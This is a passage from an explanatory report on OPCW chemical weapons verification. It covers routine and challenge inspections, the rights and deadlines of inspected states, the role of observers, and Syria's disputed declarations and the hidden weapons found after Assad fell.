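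The state also checks the inspectors' equipment when they arrive and may exclude anything without the OPCW's marks of approval. This settles in advance whether the team used an approved scale, but the scale's accuracy remains open to question because the OPCW does the calibrating.

Inspectors may interview the plant's staff only in the presence of the state's representatives, who can object to questions they think are irrelevant. If the team leader disagrees and explains why a question is relevant, the state receives the question in writing and must reply. Inspectors may note in their report that the state refused an interview or an answer, together with its reasons. Putting the question in writing protects a shift worker who might otherwise guess at a figure, and it gives the state an exact record of what was asked in case the inspectors later accuse it of evasion. But a worker who knows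 where missing chemicals went is unlikely to say so in front of a government official, and a state that is hiding something gains time to prepare its reply.

The state can use its copies of the inspectors' data to redo the calculation on the drums and look for the error. Its own staff also take the photographs that the inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy.

Samples matter when the two sides disagree about what a substance is. The state's or the plant's staff normally take them while the inspectors watch. If the inspectors report traces of a nerve agent ingredient, the state can test its own portion or duplicate. It would struggle to argue that the inspectors had contaminated a bottle its own staff filled. But the annex gives the state's test result no special weight, so the state would have to present it as a comment or in reply to a later question.

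When inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must analyse them. The organisation tests these laboratories regularly, and the results support requiring more than one. In one of the 2015 tests, five of the fourteen graded laboratories failed, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2015* (2016). At the end of 2015, five of the nineteen approved laboratories were temporarily suspended.

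If, for example, each laboratory wrongly reported a banned chemical in 1 of every 100 samples, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would make that mistake on the same sample only once in 10,000. The second laboratory would not catch a mistake made before the sample was divided, such as using a dirty bottle, but a duplicate that the state took in a separate bottle might reveal it. Part II has no rule for cases where the two laboratories disagree, although the final report must describe their equipment, methods and results.

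These safeguards are seldom used at chemical plants because inspectors rarely take samples there and usually analyse them on site, where the two-laboratory rule does not apply. Inspectors took samples at 11 of 241 industry inspections in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and 6 of 200 in 2024. However, the report form that the OPCW introduced in 2015 for plants outside the three schedules requires inspectors to list any false positives and explain how they ruled them out.

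### The last day on site

An inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unlisted plant, unless the state agrees to extend it. The debriefing must end within 24 hours after the inspection. In the case of the drums, the plant's staff would have at most five days to find a shipping note and show it to the inspectors before they left.

The inspectors meet the state's representatives and the people responsible for the site to go through the preliminary findings and try to clear up any ambiguities. They also hand over a list of the samples, documents and data they are taking away. British practice goes further than the treaty text. The inspectors show a draft to officials and plant staff, who can point out errors or trade secrets and suggest amendments. Once they have agreed on the draft, the team prints the version for signature. In India too,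 officials and plant staff review the document before anyone signs it, according to the National Authority CWC's *Verification*.

The inspectors remain the authors of the preliminary findings, and the state cannot withhold its signature to force a change, because the annex requires its representative to countersign. The representative also initials the pages. The signature only acknowledges the contents, but it is still useful to the state because the signed document records what the inspectors were prepared to write while they were on site.

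The forms for plants outside the three schedules show where each kind of disagreement goes.

| Matter | Preliminary findings | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved questions | One section called "Pending issues", with the positions of both sides | Two sections, "Issues requiring further attention" and "Uncertainties" |
| Small gaps in what the state declared | Advice on future declarations | The same advice, repeated in the summary |
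| The state's comments | An annex | An annex |
| Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues | No place for them | An annex |
| Signatures | Team leader and state | Team leader only |

The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports for Schedule 1* (2016) includes the same places for issues, uncertainties and comments in the final report on a Schedule 1 facility. Inspectors must also explain in the report how they weighed the chemicals and how precise the measurement was. A state that blames a discrepancy on measurement error can check its argument against that explanation.

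The Secretariat sorts the open questions into issues and uncertainties only when it prepares the final report in The Hague. By then the state's staff have gone back to work, and it is harder to fetch a missing invoice or reopen a storeroom.

### Ten days to write, thirty to deliver

After returning to The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may change the report as a result. The UK government expects the final report to match the preliminary findings, since everyone has discussed the main issues on site, but it still asks officials and plants to compare the two. The countersigned copy makes this possible. If the inspectors recorded thirty-eight drums on site and then allege in the final report that the plant lost two, the state can show exactly what changed.

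The inspectors must send the state the final report as soon as it is ready. The annex lets the state comment "immediately" without specifying a number of days, but the report must reach the Director-General within thirty days, which limits the time for comments. If the inspectors take the full ten days they are allowed, at most twenty remain. According to the UK guide, the report usually comes out within two weeks. If it took the full two weeks, about sixteen days would remain.

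The state's comments do not change the inspectors' text. British officials and plants may still suggest amendments at this stage, but they seldom do. The report goes forward even if the state does not comment, so a state that wants to hide chemicals gains nothing by staying silent. Waiting for a comment can delay the report by at most about twenty days, the time between the two deadlines.

The effect of a state's comment depends largely on the Director-General, because the report is confidential and he may be the first person outside the inspectorate to read both the inspectors' version and the state's. The annex allows inspectors to attach differing observations, and one of these could help the state more than its own comment, because a reader would have less reason to suspect an inspector of protecting the state.

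### How the plant's objections reach the OPCW

The right to comment belongs to the state, but the plant's staff usually know far more about the drums, so governments pass the report on to the company.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the American procedure under *Post-inspection activities*. When the final report arrives from the OPCW, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, forwards it to the plant. The Bureau must give the plant at least seven working days to comment, and it considers those comments "to the extent possible" when writing its own. It also sends the plant a letter listing whatever needs follow-up, such as a corrected declaration.

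Seven working days are nine to eleven calendar days. If the report arrived on the tenth day after the inspection, the plant's minimum period would end between the nineteenth and twenty-first days. The government would then have nine to eleven days to consider the plant's comments, write its own and return them before the thirty days ran out. This is enough time to find a shipping note, but probably too little to commission a new chemical analysis and debate the results.

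In India, the inspected plant receives a copy of the preliminary findings, and the final report arrives within ten days for comments. India had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024, so its officials and many of its plants are familiar with the process. Britain receives about ten inspections a year.

Under the American rule, the plant sends its comments to the Bureau, which decides what to tell the OPCW. The plant and the government may want different things. In Britain, a plant can be prosecuted if its poor records lead to an uncertainty, the most serious kind of entry. Its managers might want to contest every line, while a government that wants to show it cooperates might prefer to concede the point and correct the declaration. A mistaken statement about the plant could then stay in the report because the state did not think it worth disputing.

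### When the Director-General must act

Under paragraph 64 of Part II, the Director-General must seek clarification if a report contains uncertainties or if the National Authority did not cooperate with the inspectors as it should have. Under paragraph 65, he must go to the Executive Council if the uncertainties "cannot be removed" or if the facts suggest a breach.

If the inspectors found a nerve agent in an undeclared workshop, the facts would suggest a breach, and the text does not require the Director-General to wait for the state's explanation before informing the Council. The state could still explain itself to the Council, but only after the Council had heard of the finding. If the inspectors could not account for two drums because half the records were missing, the Director-General would have to approach the state before going to the Council. The deadlines that protect the process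 end on the thirtieth day, and Part II does not limit how long this exchange may last. The Director-General must judge for himself when an uncertainty cannot be resolved.

The closest thing to a limit is a 2004 Council decision that gave states 90 days to answer the Secretariat's requests to clarify their declarations. These requests often concern small matters, such as whether a plant is large enough to be inspected. In 2015 the Secretariat resolved such questions quickly by talking to the states concerned and sent no formal requests about them.

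Paragraph 64 refers to "uncertainties" but not to "issues requiring further attention", a category the OPCW created for its reports. The label chosen in The Hague can therefore decide whether the Director-General must act. The UK guide describes the three grades inspectors use.

- They mark a point "gather further information" when a declaration has a small error, such as an old address or the wrong number of plants. The state corrects it the next time it declares.
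- An issue requiring further attention is more serious. A plant may have carried out an activity that it should have declared, or its production figures may be badly wrong. The state usually has to correct and resubmit the declaration.
- An uncertainty means that inspectors could not do their job, either because the plant lacked or withheld the records for the calculation, or because it did not give them enough access to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

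Under these descriptions, a plant with no records would be judged more harshly than one whose complete records show a gap. This is sensible, because a state can explain a gap, but inspectors cannot check an explanation without records. The descriptions also mean that an undeclared activity, which could be the first sign of a weapons programme, may count only as an issue requiring further attention, with a new declaration as the remedy. Inspectors would have to tell the Council only if they judged that the facts suggested a breach.

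### Issues raised and issues closed

The OPCW publishes how many issues its inspectors raise at industry sites. The figures for 2015 and 2024 are similar.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 | 200 |
| Inspections with an issue requiring further attention | 10 | 11 |
| "Gather further information" | 179 observations | 108 inspections |
| Visits to plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection | 7 | 3 |

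In 2015 the serious issues arose mostly at plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors found them in six of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections and three of the 19 Schedule 3 inspections, compared with one of the 169 inspections of unlisted plants. In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties at industry sites, so the duty to seek clarification did not arise on that ground.

The absence of uncertainties may mean that the plants had nothing to hide, or that the debriefing settles most of the hard questions before the final report. The Secretariat may also be reluctant to use a label that other governments read as an accusation, as Trapp found it reluctant to speak of non-compliance. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show how many pending issues disappeared between the preliminary findings and the final report.

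They also do not give the number of issues closed. They show that inspectors raised issues at eleven sites in 2024, but not how many of the states later corrected a declaration, how many persuaded the Secretariat that the inspectors were wrong, or how long either took. The UK guide treats these issues as errors that the plant and the government must correct, which suggests that states usually correct their declarations and that the inspectors are mostly right. But the guide describes practice in only one country.

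Trade figures give a better idea of how often declarations disagree without any wrongdoing. When one member state exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both declare the amount, and the OPCW records a discrepancy if the two figures differ by more than a set threshold. For 2014, 509 of 748 transfers showed a discrepancy. For 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare (70%) showed one, and 89 states were involved. The Secretariat's remedies include training officials and working with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own customs codes, so it evidently treats much of the problem as clerical. Treating every discrepancy as a suspected diversion would have put nearly half of the Convention's 193 members under suspicion, making it harder to identify a state that really was diverting chemicals.

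## Challenge inspections: the inspected state's rights and the accuser's observer

Routine industry inspections start from plants that the state itself has declared, so inspectors would have no reason to visit a secret nerve agent workshop that a government had left off its declaration. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any member state demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may get as little as twelve hours' notice of the location.

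A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another government, which may be relying on evidence it would rather not show and may send its own observer. The inspected state has to answer both the inspectors and the accuser while protecting any legitimate secrets at the site.

### Asking for an explanation first

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments should try to settle their doubts by exchanging information before they ask for an inspection. A state that receives a question from another must, within ten days, send enough information to answer it and explain how that information resolves the doubt.

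An accused state can use this procedure too. In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, with a nerve agent, and German doctors treated him in Berlin. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reported that Russia's mission to the OPCW wrote to Germany's on 23 September, demanding the test results and clinical samples that Germany held. HSToday described questions put to Russia under the same paragraph. An innocent state could make the same demand to see the laboratory evidence against it.

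A state can also send its question through the Executive Council, which involves other governments. The Director-General forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused state answers within ten days, and the Council passes the answer on within another 24 hours, so the first round takes about twelve days at most. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for further clarification, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. Article IX sets no deadline for the second answer or the experts' report. But if the doubt remains after 60 days, or seems urgent sooner, the requesting state may ask for a special session of the full conference of member states.

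France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain began such an exchange on 5 March 2026, when they sent the Council a question for Russia. Navalny had died in a Russian prison in 2024, and in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government pressed Russia to answer about his death and about epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day deadline, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, the sixtieth day after the question, which suggests that the reply had not satisfied the five governments.

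Sudan's case shows that a state can also respond to a request for clarification without giving enough detail. The United States accuses the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reported that Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, told member states on 24 November that some of them had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. She was disappointed that the Secretariat had still not received sufficiently detailed information.

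The requesting state alone judges whether an answer is adequate, so an honest state cannot close the matter by answering well, as it sometimes can with an IAEA inspector. It may ask the Council to clarify a situation that has cast doubt on its own conduct. But it cannot insist that its accuser ask questions before demanding an inspection, because Article IX preserves the right to demand one throughout.

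### Twelve hours to stop a request

The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the request to give the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the rule that the requesting state thinks the other has broken. It must also include the information behind the suspicion and the observer's name. The Director-General checks whether the request is complete but doesn't assess whether the suspicion is true.

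The inspection then goes ahead unless the Council stops it within twelve hours of receiving the request. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping the inspection takes three quarters of all 41 Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. If both states held seats, nine of the other 39 members could ensure that the inspection went ahead by not voting to stop it.

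This makes it very hard for a guilty state to avoid inspection with the help of allies on the Council, but it also gives an innocent state little protection against a malicious request. The Director-General need only send the inspected state the request twelve hours before the inspectors arrive, and by then the Council's own twelve-hour deadline may have passed. Council members may not even know which site they are voting on, because the requesting state can supply the location after the request.

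An innocent state has no remedy until the inspection is over. After the final report, the Council must consider whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost.

### Five days from notice to entry

The times in the table run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. Each is the latest that Part X allows for an undeclared site.

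| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state has the request and the site's location |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state has accepted the boundary that the requesting state drew, or proposed another; talks at the point of entry end |
| 36 hours | The state has brought the inspectors to the site's boundary |
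| 108 hours | Up to 72 hours of further talks at the site are over, and inspectors can enter |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building or security fence that the requesting state wants to include. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the original, so the inspected state cannot put a building off limits by disputing the line. If the two states still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final, but it must still give the inspectors access inside the original one by the 108th hour.

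A state that used every hour available could keep inspectors out for four and a half days after they landed, or five days after it received notice. But at most declared plants, it must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and the briefing may last no more than three hours, so the inspectors can be inside in little more than a day.

The inspectors can work while they wait. Once they reach either boundary, they can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. They can also film the exits, log the traffic, and inspect departing vehicles under agreed limits.

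But a state that wanted to empty a building would start as soon as it received notice. If it gets only the minimum notice, nobody has to record the traffic for the first 24 hours, twelve before the inspectors land and twelve after. From then until the inspectors reach the boundary, the state can keep the record itself. At no stage may inspectors search people or private passenger cars on their way out. A chemist could therefore carry out a flask or a notebook in a coat, though moving two drums would probably take a van.

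Emptying a building does not necessarily remove the evidence. At Turquzabad, inspectors found uranium particles three months after crews had scraped the ground, and nerve agent residue can also survive in drains and concrete. In five days a state can remove the drums, and perhaps the records identifying who filled them, but traces of the contents may remain.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours, compared with up to 96 for a routine Schedule 2 inspection. The inspection can run longer only if the inspected state agrees. An innocent state may want to agree if the inspectors have not finished checking its explanation by then.

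### Covering a secret and still answering the suspicion

Suppose the requesting state believes that the two missing drums are in a shed at an air base, next to a hall where technicians repair secret radar. The inspected state must let the inspectors find out whether the drums are there, but it need not let them study the radar. Under the compromise that Part X calls managed access, the state and the inspectors negotiate how far the team may go in each place, what it may sample and what the state will do on the team's behalf.

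The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases it can let only individual inspectors into a room. It can also limit the laboratory to reporting whether a sample contains chemicals on the Convention's lists or their breakdown products. This stops the analysis from revealing a secret fuel or coating. However, the Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and some, such as epibatidine, are not on the lists, so a laboratory working under that limit could find the poison and not report it.

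A state with many sensitive buildings may ask the inspectors to choose only a share of them to enter. If a base has 20 such buildings, one of which holds the suspected drums, and the inspectors may enter five, a random choice would give them a one in four chance of picking the right building. Their real chance should be better, because they choose the buildings themselves and already know what the requesting state suspects.

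Under managed access, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. Examples in Part X include lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At the air base, an escort might raise the cover far enough to show a radar cabinet bolted to the floor, with no space for a drum behind it. An innocent state can do this at once, but a state that has to account for particles from events years earlier, as Iran did, may have nothing left to show.

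A guilty state can abuse these rights by covering or closing off too much. Under Part X, a state may not use the protections to hide a breach, but inspectors have no power to remove a cover. They can only report how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job. The Council then decides how to interpret a restriction, such as a shed kept closed for three days. Excessive restrictions may increase suspicion of the state, but they can also leave the Council without the facts it needs.

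The inspectors also may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion in the request, unless the inspected state asks them to. An innocent state could use that exception to have the team record information in its favour that might otherwise be left out.

### The observer works for the accuser

No citizen of the requesting state or the inspected state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state can instead send an observer, who may be its own citizen or a citizen of a third member state. The observer is there to protect the requesting state's interest in a thorough inspection, so the inspected state should not treat the observer as a neutral witness. The inspected state has its own representatives to argue its side.

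| | What the observer may do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| See | Go to the boundary that the team reaches first, and enter the site | The inspected state decides how much access to give |
| Hear | Learn from the inspectors how the inspection is going and what they have found | Part X gives the observer no right to see the draft of the final report |
| Say | Make recommendations to the inspectors | The inspectors decide how far to follow them |
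| Report home | Contact the requesting state's embassy throughout, or its government if there is no embassy | The inspected state provides the means of communication |

These rules give an observer no right to take samples, question staff or order the inspectors into a building. An observer who thinks the escorts are steering the team away from a shed can tell the team leader. The requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

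The observer can make a false finding harder to correct, because the inspectors must share their findings with the observer during the inspection. If a field test on the second day wrongly suggests a nerve agent, the requesting government may know that evening. A laboratory could later show that the test was wrong, but the inspected state cannot make the requesting government withdraw anything it has said in the meantime. The state's best protection is to dispute the test on the spot, with the observer present.

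An observer can also help an innocent state. The requesting state will find it harder to claim afterwards that the escorts tricked the inspectors if its own observer saw that the shed was empty. If the observer reports that access was generous, the requesting state may also drop the matter sooner than it would on the inspectors' word.

The inspected state may refuse the observer, but it should accept as a rule, and the final report must record any refusal. A state might have a good reason to refuse, such as evidence that the proposed observer is an intelligence officer. Article IX does not require the report to give the reason, so a state that refuses would be wise to explain itself in writing. The inspection continues without the observer, so refusing does not delay a finding, though it may make other governments more suspicious.

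The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments opened for signature in 1996 and which has never entered into force, has similar rules for inspecting the site of a suspected nuclear test. It also lets the inspected state refuse an observer and has the inspection report record the refusal. There are several differences:

- Up to three observers may attend, counting those of all the requesting states together. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a request names one.
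- The inspected state must accept or refuse an observer within twelve hours after the treaty's council approves the inspection. Article IX sets no separate deadline for this.
- The inspection can last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70, so an observer could be reporting home for months instead of days.
- An inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the council's 51 members. The inspected state therefore has a real chance to win the argument before any observer sets out.

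The test-ban treaty also gives the inspected state only 48 hours to comment on a draft report. The Director-General must adopt the state's proposed changes wherever possible and annex its comments to the report.

### A draft the state can try to change

After a challenge inspection, the Secretariat writes a short preliminary report and then a fuller one that the inspected state can try to change. The inspectors must submit the preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters, and the Director-General promptly sends it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Council. Part X gives the inspected state no right to amend the preliminary report, so a serious finding can reach the Council about two weeks after the state first received notice, even if the state disputes it.

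The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it thinks should stay inside the Secretariat, and it may propose changes to the draft. The Secretariat must consider the proposed changes and adopt them "wherever possible", but "using its own discretion". The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection, although the copy of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the U.S. government's treaty website omits several words here, so that the 30 days seem to start when the report is distributed.

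After a routine inspection the state can only annex its comments, but after a challenge inspection the Secretariat must change the text at the state's request if it reasonably can. For example, it would have little reason to refuse to describe the two drums as "not found in the buildings inspected" instead of "missing". But it should refuse a request to delete a positive test result, because that would make the report less accurate.

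The requesting state and the Council already have the preliminary report, so they would notice if a positive test disappeared from the final one. They would also notice a genuine correction, so the inspected state should make sure the final report explains it.

The state's reply cannot delay the final report beyond the thirtieth day. If the draft arrives on the last permitted day, the state and the Secretariat have ten days in total to propose, check and write in any changes. The Secretariat could give the state more time by sending the draft earlier.

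The final report summarises the facts, and the Secretariat keeps the detailed evidence about the suspected non-compliance in a separate appendix. The Director-General sends the report to all member states, and sends the Council the written assessments of both the requesting and the inspected state. Both states may take part when the Council reviews the report. Article IX requires the Council to begin the review as soon as it receives the report, but sets no deadline for finishing it.

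### What practice inspections have tested

Governments tried out challenge inspections before they agreed to them. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time, with no right of refusal, but it had softened its position by 1991. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s. British officials concluded that if a site was well prepared, inspectors could usually learn enough to judge a suspicion without the site's secrets being exposed. Their experience helped shape the rules on managed access.

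A practice inspection cannot show how a state with something to hide would behave, because the hosts have volunteered and want the exercise to succeed. The trials were good evidence that an honest state could protect its radar and still clear its name, but poor evidence of how often a dishonest state would manage to hide the drums.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists a course in Slovakia in May 2025, where 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents, as well as training in interviews and diplomatic negotiation. It also reports that, at the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, 107 had not supplied any record of the radio frequencies that inspectors could use, and 20 had given no visa information or not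 enough.

Late visas and flight permits could matter more than the 108 hours allowed for access. Every access deadline runs from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, so a late document postpones the inspection without using up any of the state's time. The Convention obliges members to arrange visas and permits in advance, but a state that has neglected to do so could gain days before the deadlines start to run.

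### Why no state has asked for one

According to the OPCW, no member state requested a challenge inspection, or the related investigation of alleged use of chemical weapons, between the Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025. Press accounts of the disputes over Russia and Sudan since then describe demands and requests for clarification, but no challenge inspection. There are therefore no known cases to show how often the Secretariat would accept a state's changes to a draft, or how many states would refuse an observer.

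In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". No government has made one in nearly three decades, so the first to do so would have to justify going first as well as its suspicion.

The OPCW says challenge inspections have gone unused because governments designed them for a different security and political environment. After chemical attacks, member states have instead asked it for missions tailored to the case, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. These missions have obvious advantages when the victims and samples are in a country that wants the inspectors to come. But an invited mission in Berlin could test Navalny's blood, not search a building in Russia, so the use of such missions does not explain why no state has demanded to see a suspected laboratory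 in a country that does not want inspectors.

The procedure's design probably also discourages governments from requesting inspections. The requesting state must give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. The accused state may then have five days to clear the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the report as proof of its innocence and ask the Council to consider whether its accuser abused the right to request an inspection. A government that is only fairly sure of its evidence has good reason to keep to written questions. It may also expect the accused state to request a challenge inspection in return.

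Written questions and sanctions let a government press its case while keeping control of the evidence. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors in Sudan. It rejected Sudan's national committee of inquiry as a substitute and confirmed a second round of sanctions based on its own technical analysis. MyJoyOnline reported that Human Rights Watch had called in October 2025 for an OPCW investigation, including by challenge inspection. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection but did not, perhaps partly because inspectors would have to work amid fighting between two armies.

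Russia is not a battlefield in the same way, and the political consequences of a request seem the better explanation there. FDD (2026), an American research group that wants tougher action against Russia, complained in February that member states had issued statements and asked for clarification without starting a formal investigation. In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General reminded the Council that the Secretariat cannot begin an investigation on its own (OPCW, 2025). However strong the suspicion, the twelve-hour notice and the 84-hour inspection cannot begin unless a government makes a request.

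## Syria: disputed declarations and disputed reports of chemical attacks

Many governments suspected that Syria under Bashar al-Assad was keeping chemical weapons it had promised to give up, yet none requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW instead spent ten years asking Syria to explain gaps in its declaration, while separate teams investigated reports of chemical attacks. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives to the inspectors, who can now check some of his government's answers.

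### Ten years of questions about the declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under American and Russian pressure and the threat of air strikes. A month earlier, rockets had released nerve gas on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killing roughly 1,400 people according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but the dispute was about what it had left out of its declaration.

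In 2014 the Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check Syria's declaration. When the team noticed a gap, it raised an "outstanding issue" with Syria's National Authority, and the issue stayed open until the Secretariat had enough information to close it. Syria could either explain the gap convincingly or concede it and amend the declaration.

In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW counted 19 amendments to Syria's declaration, which added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on five chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. The number and range of these amendments suggest that the government was admitting things when it had to, rather than correcting an oversight.

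The figures for later years come from the OPCW Director-General's monthly report of 24 May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*.

| | End of 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues raised since 2014 | 24 | 26 |
| Resolved | 4 | 7 |
| Still open | 20 | 19 |

The Secretariat had reported the three later closures by 28 November 2024, ten days before Assad fled. All seven issues therefore closed while his government was still answering the Secretariat's questions, so the consultations did settle some of them. But the totals do not show whether the Secretariat closed an issue because Syria explained it or because Syria admitted it.

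### Nerve agent ingredients, storage tanks and a visa

One open issue concerns a plant that Syria declared as a production facility but said had never made a particular chemical warfare agent. In September 2020 inspectors took samples from large storage containers there, and laboratories found that agent in the samples.

An innocent explanation was possible. Workers might have made the agent at another site that Syria had already declared and moved it to the plant for storage, or they might have brought in used containers. Either would have left evidence that Syria could show the inspectors, such as transport records or a second site with matching residues. The OPCW found Syria's explanations insufficient and opened a formal issue in April 2021. Its annual report does not describe those explanations, and the Director-General's fuller reports to the Council on the declaration are classified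 as highly protected.

The two sides had held 24 rounds of consultations by then. The next round took place two and a half years later, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The Secretariat proposed other dates and meeting places, but each time the visa refusal or Syria's financial conditions prevented a meeting. A reduced team went to Syria in January and April 2023, where it interviewed people, visited sites and took samples, but the two sides' experts held no technical discussions. Syria received the whole team in October 2023. The two sides reviewed every open issue but did not agree to close any that year.

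Syria first made a flat statement about the containers in its declaration, then gave explanations that did not satisfy the inspectors, and then kept out the person best placed to question those explanations. An inspected state may have good reason to object to an individual inspector, but this objection stopped the whole consultation, and no deadline forced Syria to accept a substitute procedure.

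In November 2018 inspectors at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, detected a chemical from a group that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. Syria discussed the finding mostly through diplomatic notes. When inspectors raised it again in December 2023, Syria gave them no new technical information.

### What the delay cost

The consultations did not delay the Secretariat's reports. The Secretariat repeatedly told the Executive Council that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, and it also reported monthly to the Security Council, so governments knew of the gaps throughout. But a report that the declaration could not be confirmed was weaker than a finding that Syria had kept weapons, and Syria could cite the next round of talks as evidence of cooperation.

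Investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in March and April 2017, three years into the consultations. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare every chemical weapon it still held and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the conference of member states suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member.

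Seven years had passed since the consultations began, and Syria's right to explain accounts for only part of that time, because governments were also divided. Trapp writes that the OPCW's ways of managing compliance worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria polarised its decision-making bodies. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks. A clear finding in 2015 might have met the same resistance.

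### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, visited Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). The first teams followed in March and April. The new authorities gave them visas, escorts and full access to sites and staff, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

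The evidence then accumulated quickly:

- In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in the ground. The samples contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples, taken in January 2026, revealed another agent.
- In January and March 2026 the authorities handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents. The last three alone held more than 7,500 pages.
- In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared places in the northern coastal and central areas and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages.

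Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta. In June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions. An OPCW team watched 42 bombs being destroyed in August.

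These finds make it possible to judge some of what Assad's government had told the inspectors.

| What Assad's government maintained | What has come to light since | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Its declaration, with the amendments, was complete | A production facility, two stores and dozens of munitions at undeclared places | False |
| It had never used chemical weapons | Hidden munitions of the types used in three attacks | Much harder to believe, though a matching bomb does not by itself identify who dropped it |
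| The plant with the storage containers had never made the agent found in them | The OPCW had announced no resolution by May 2026 | Unsettled |
| The answers that closed seven issues | The OPCW is reassessing the whole programme | Still accepted |

The falsehood in the first row was almost certainly deliberate. Plants often lose track of two drums through bad bookkeeping, but an army is unlikely to forget dozens of bombs at several sites. Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the finds proved an attempt at active deception. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* goes further and calls the 2013 declaration a fraud. He runs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which campaigned against Assad, so his verdict is unsurprising, but the physical evidence supports it on this point.

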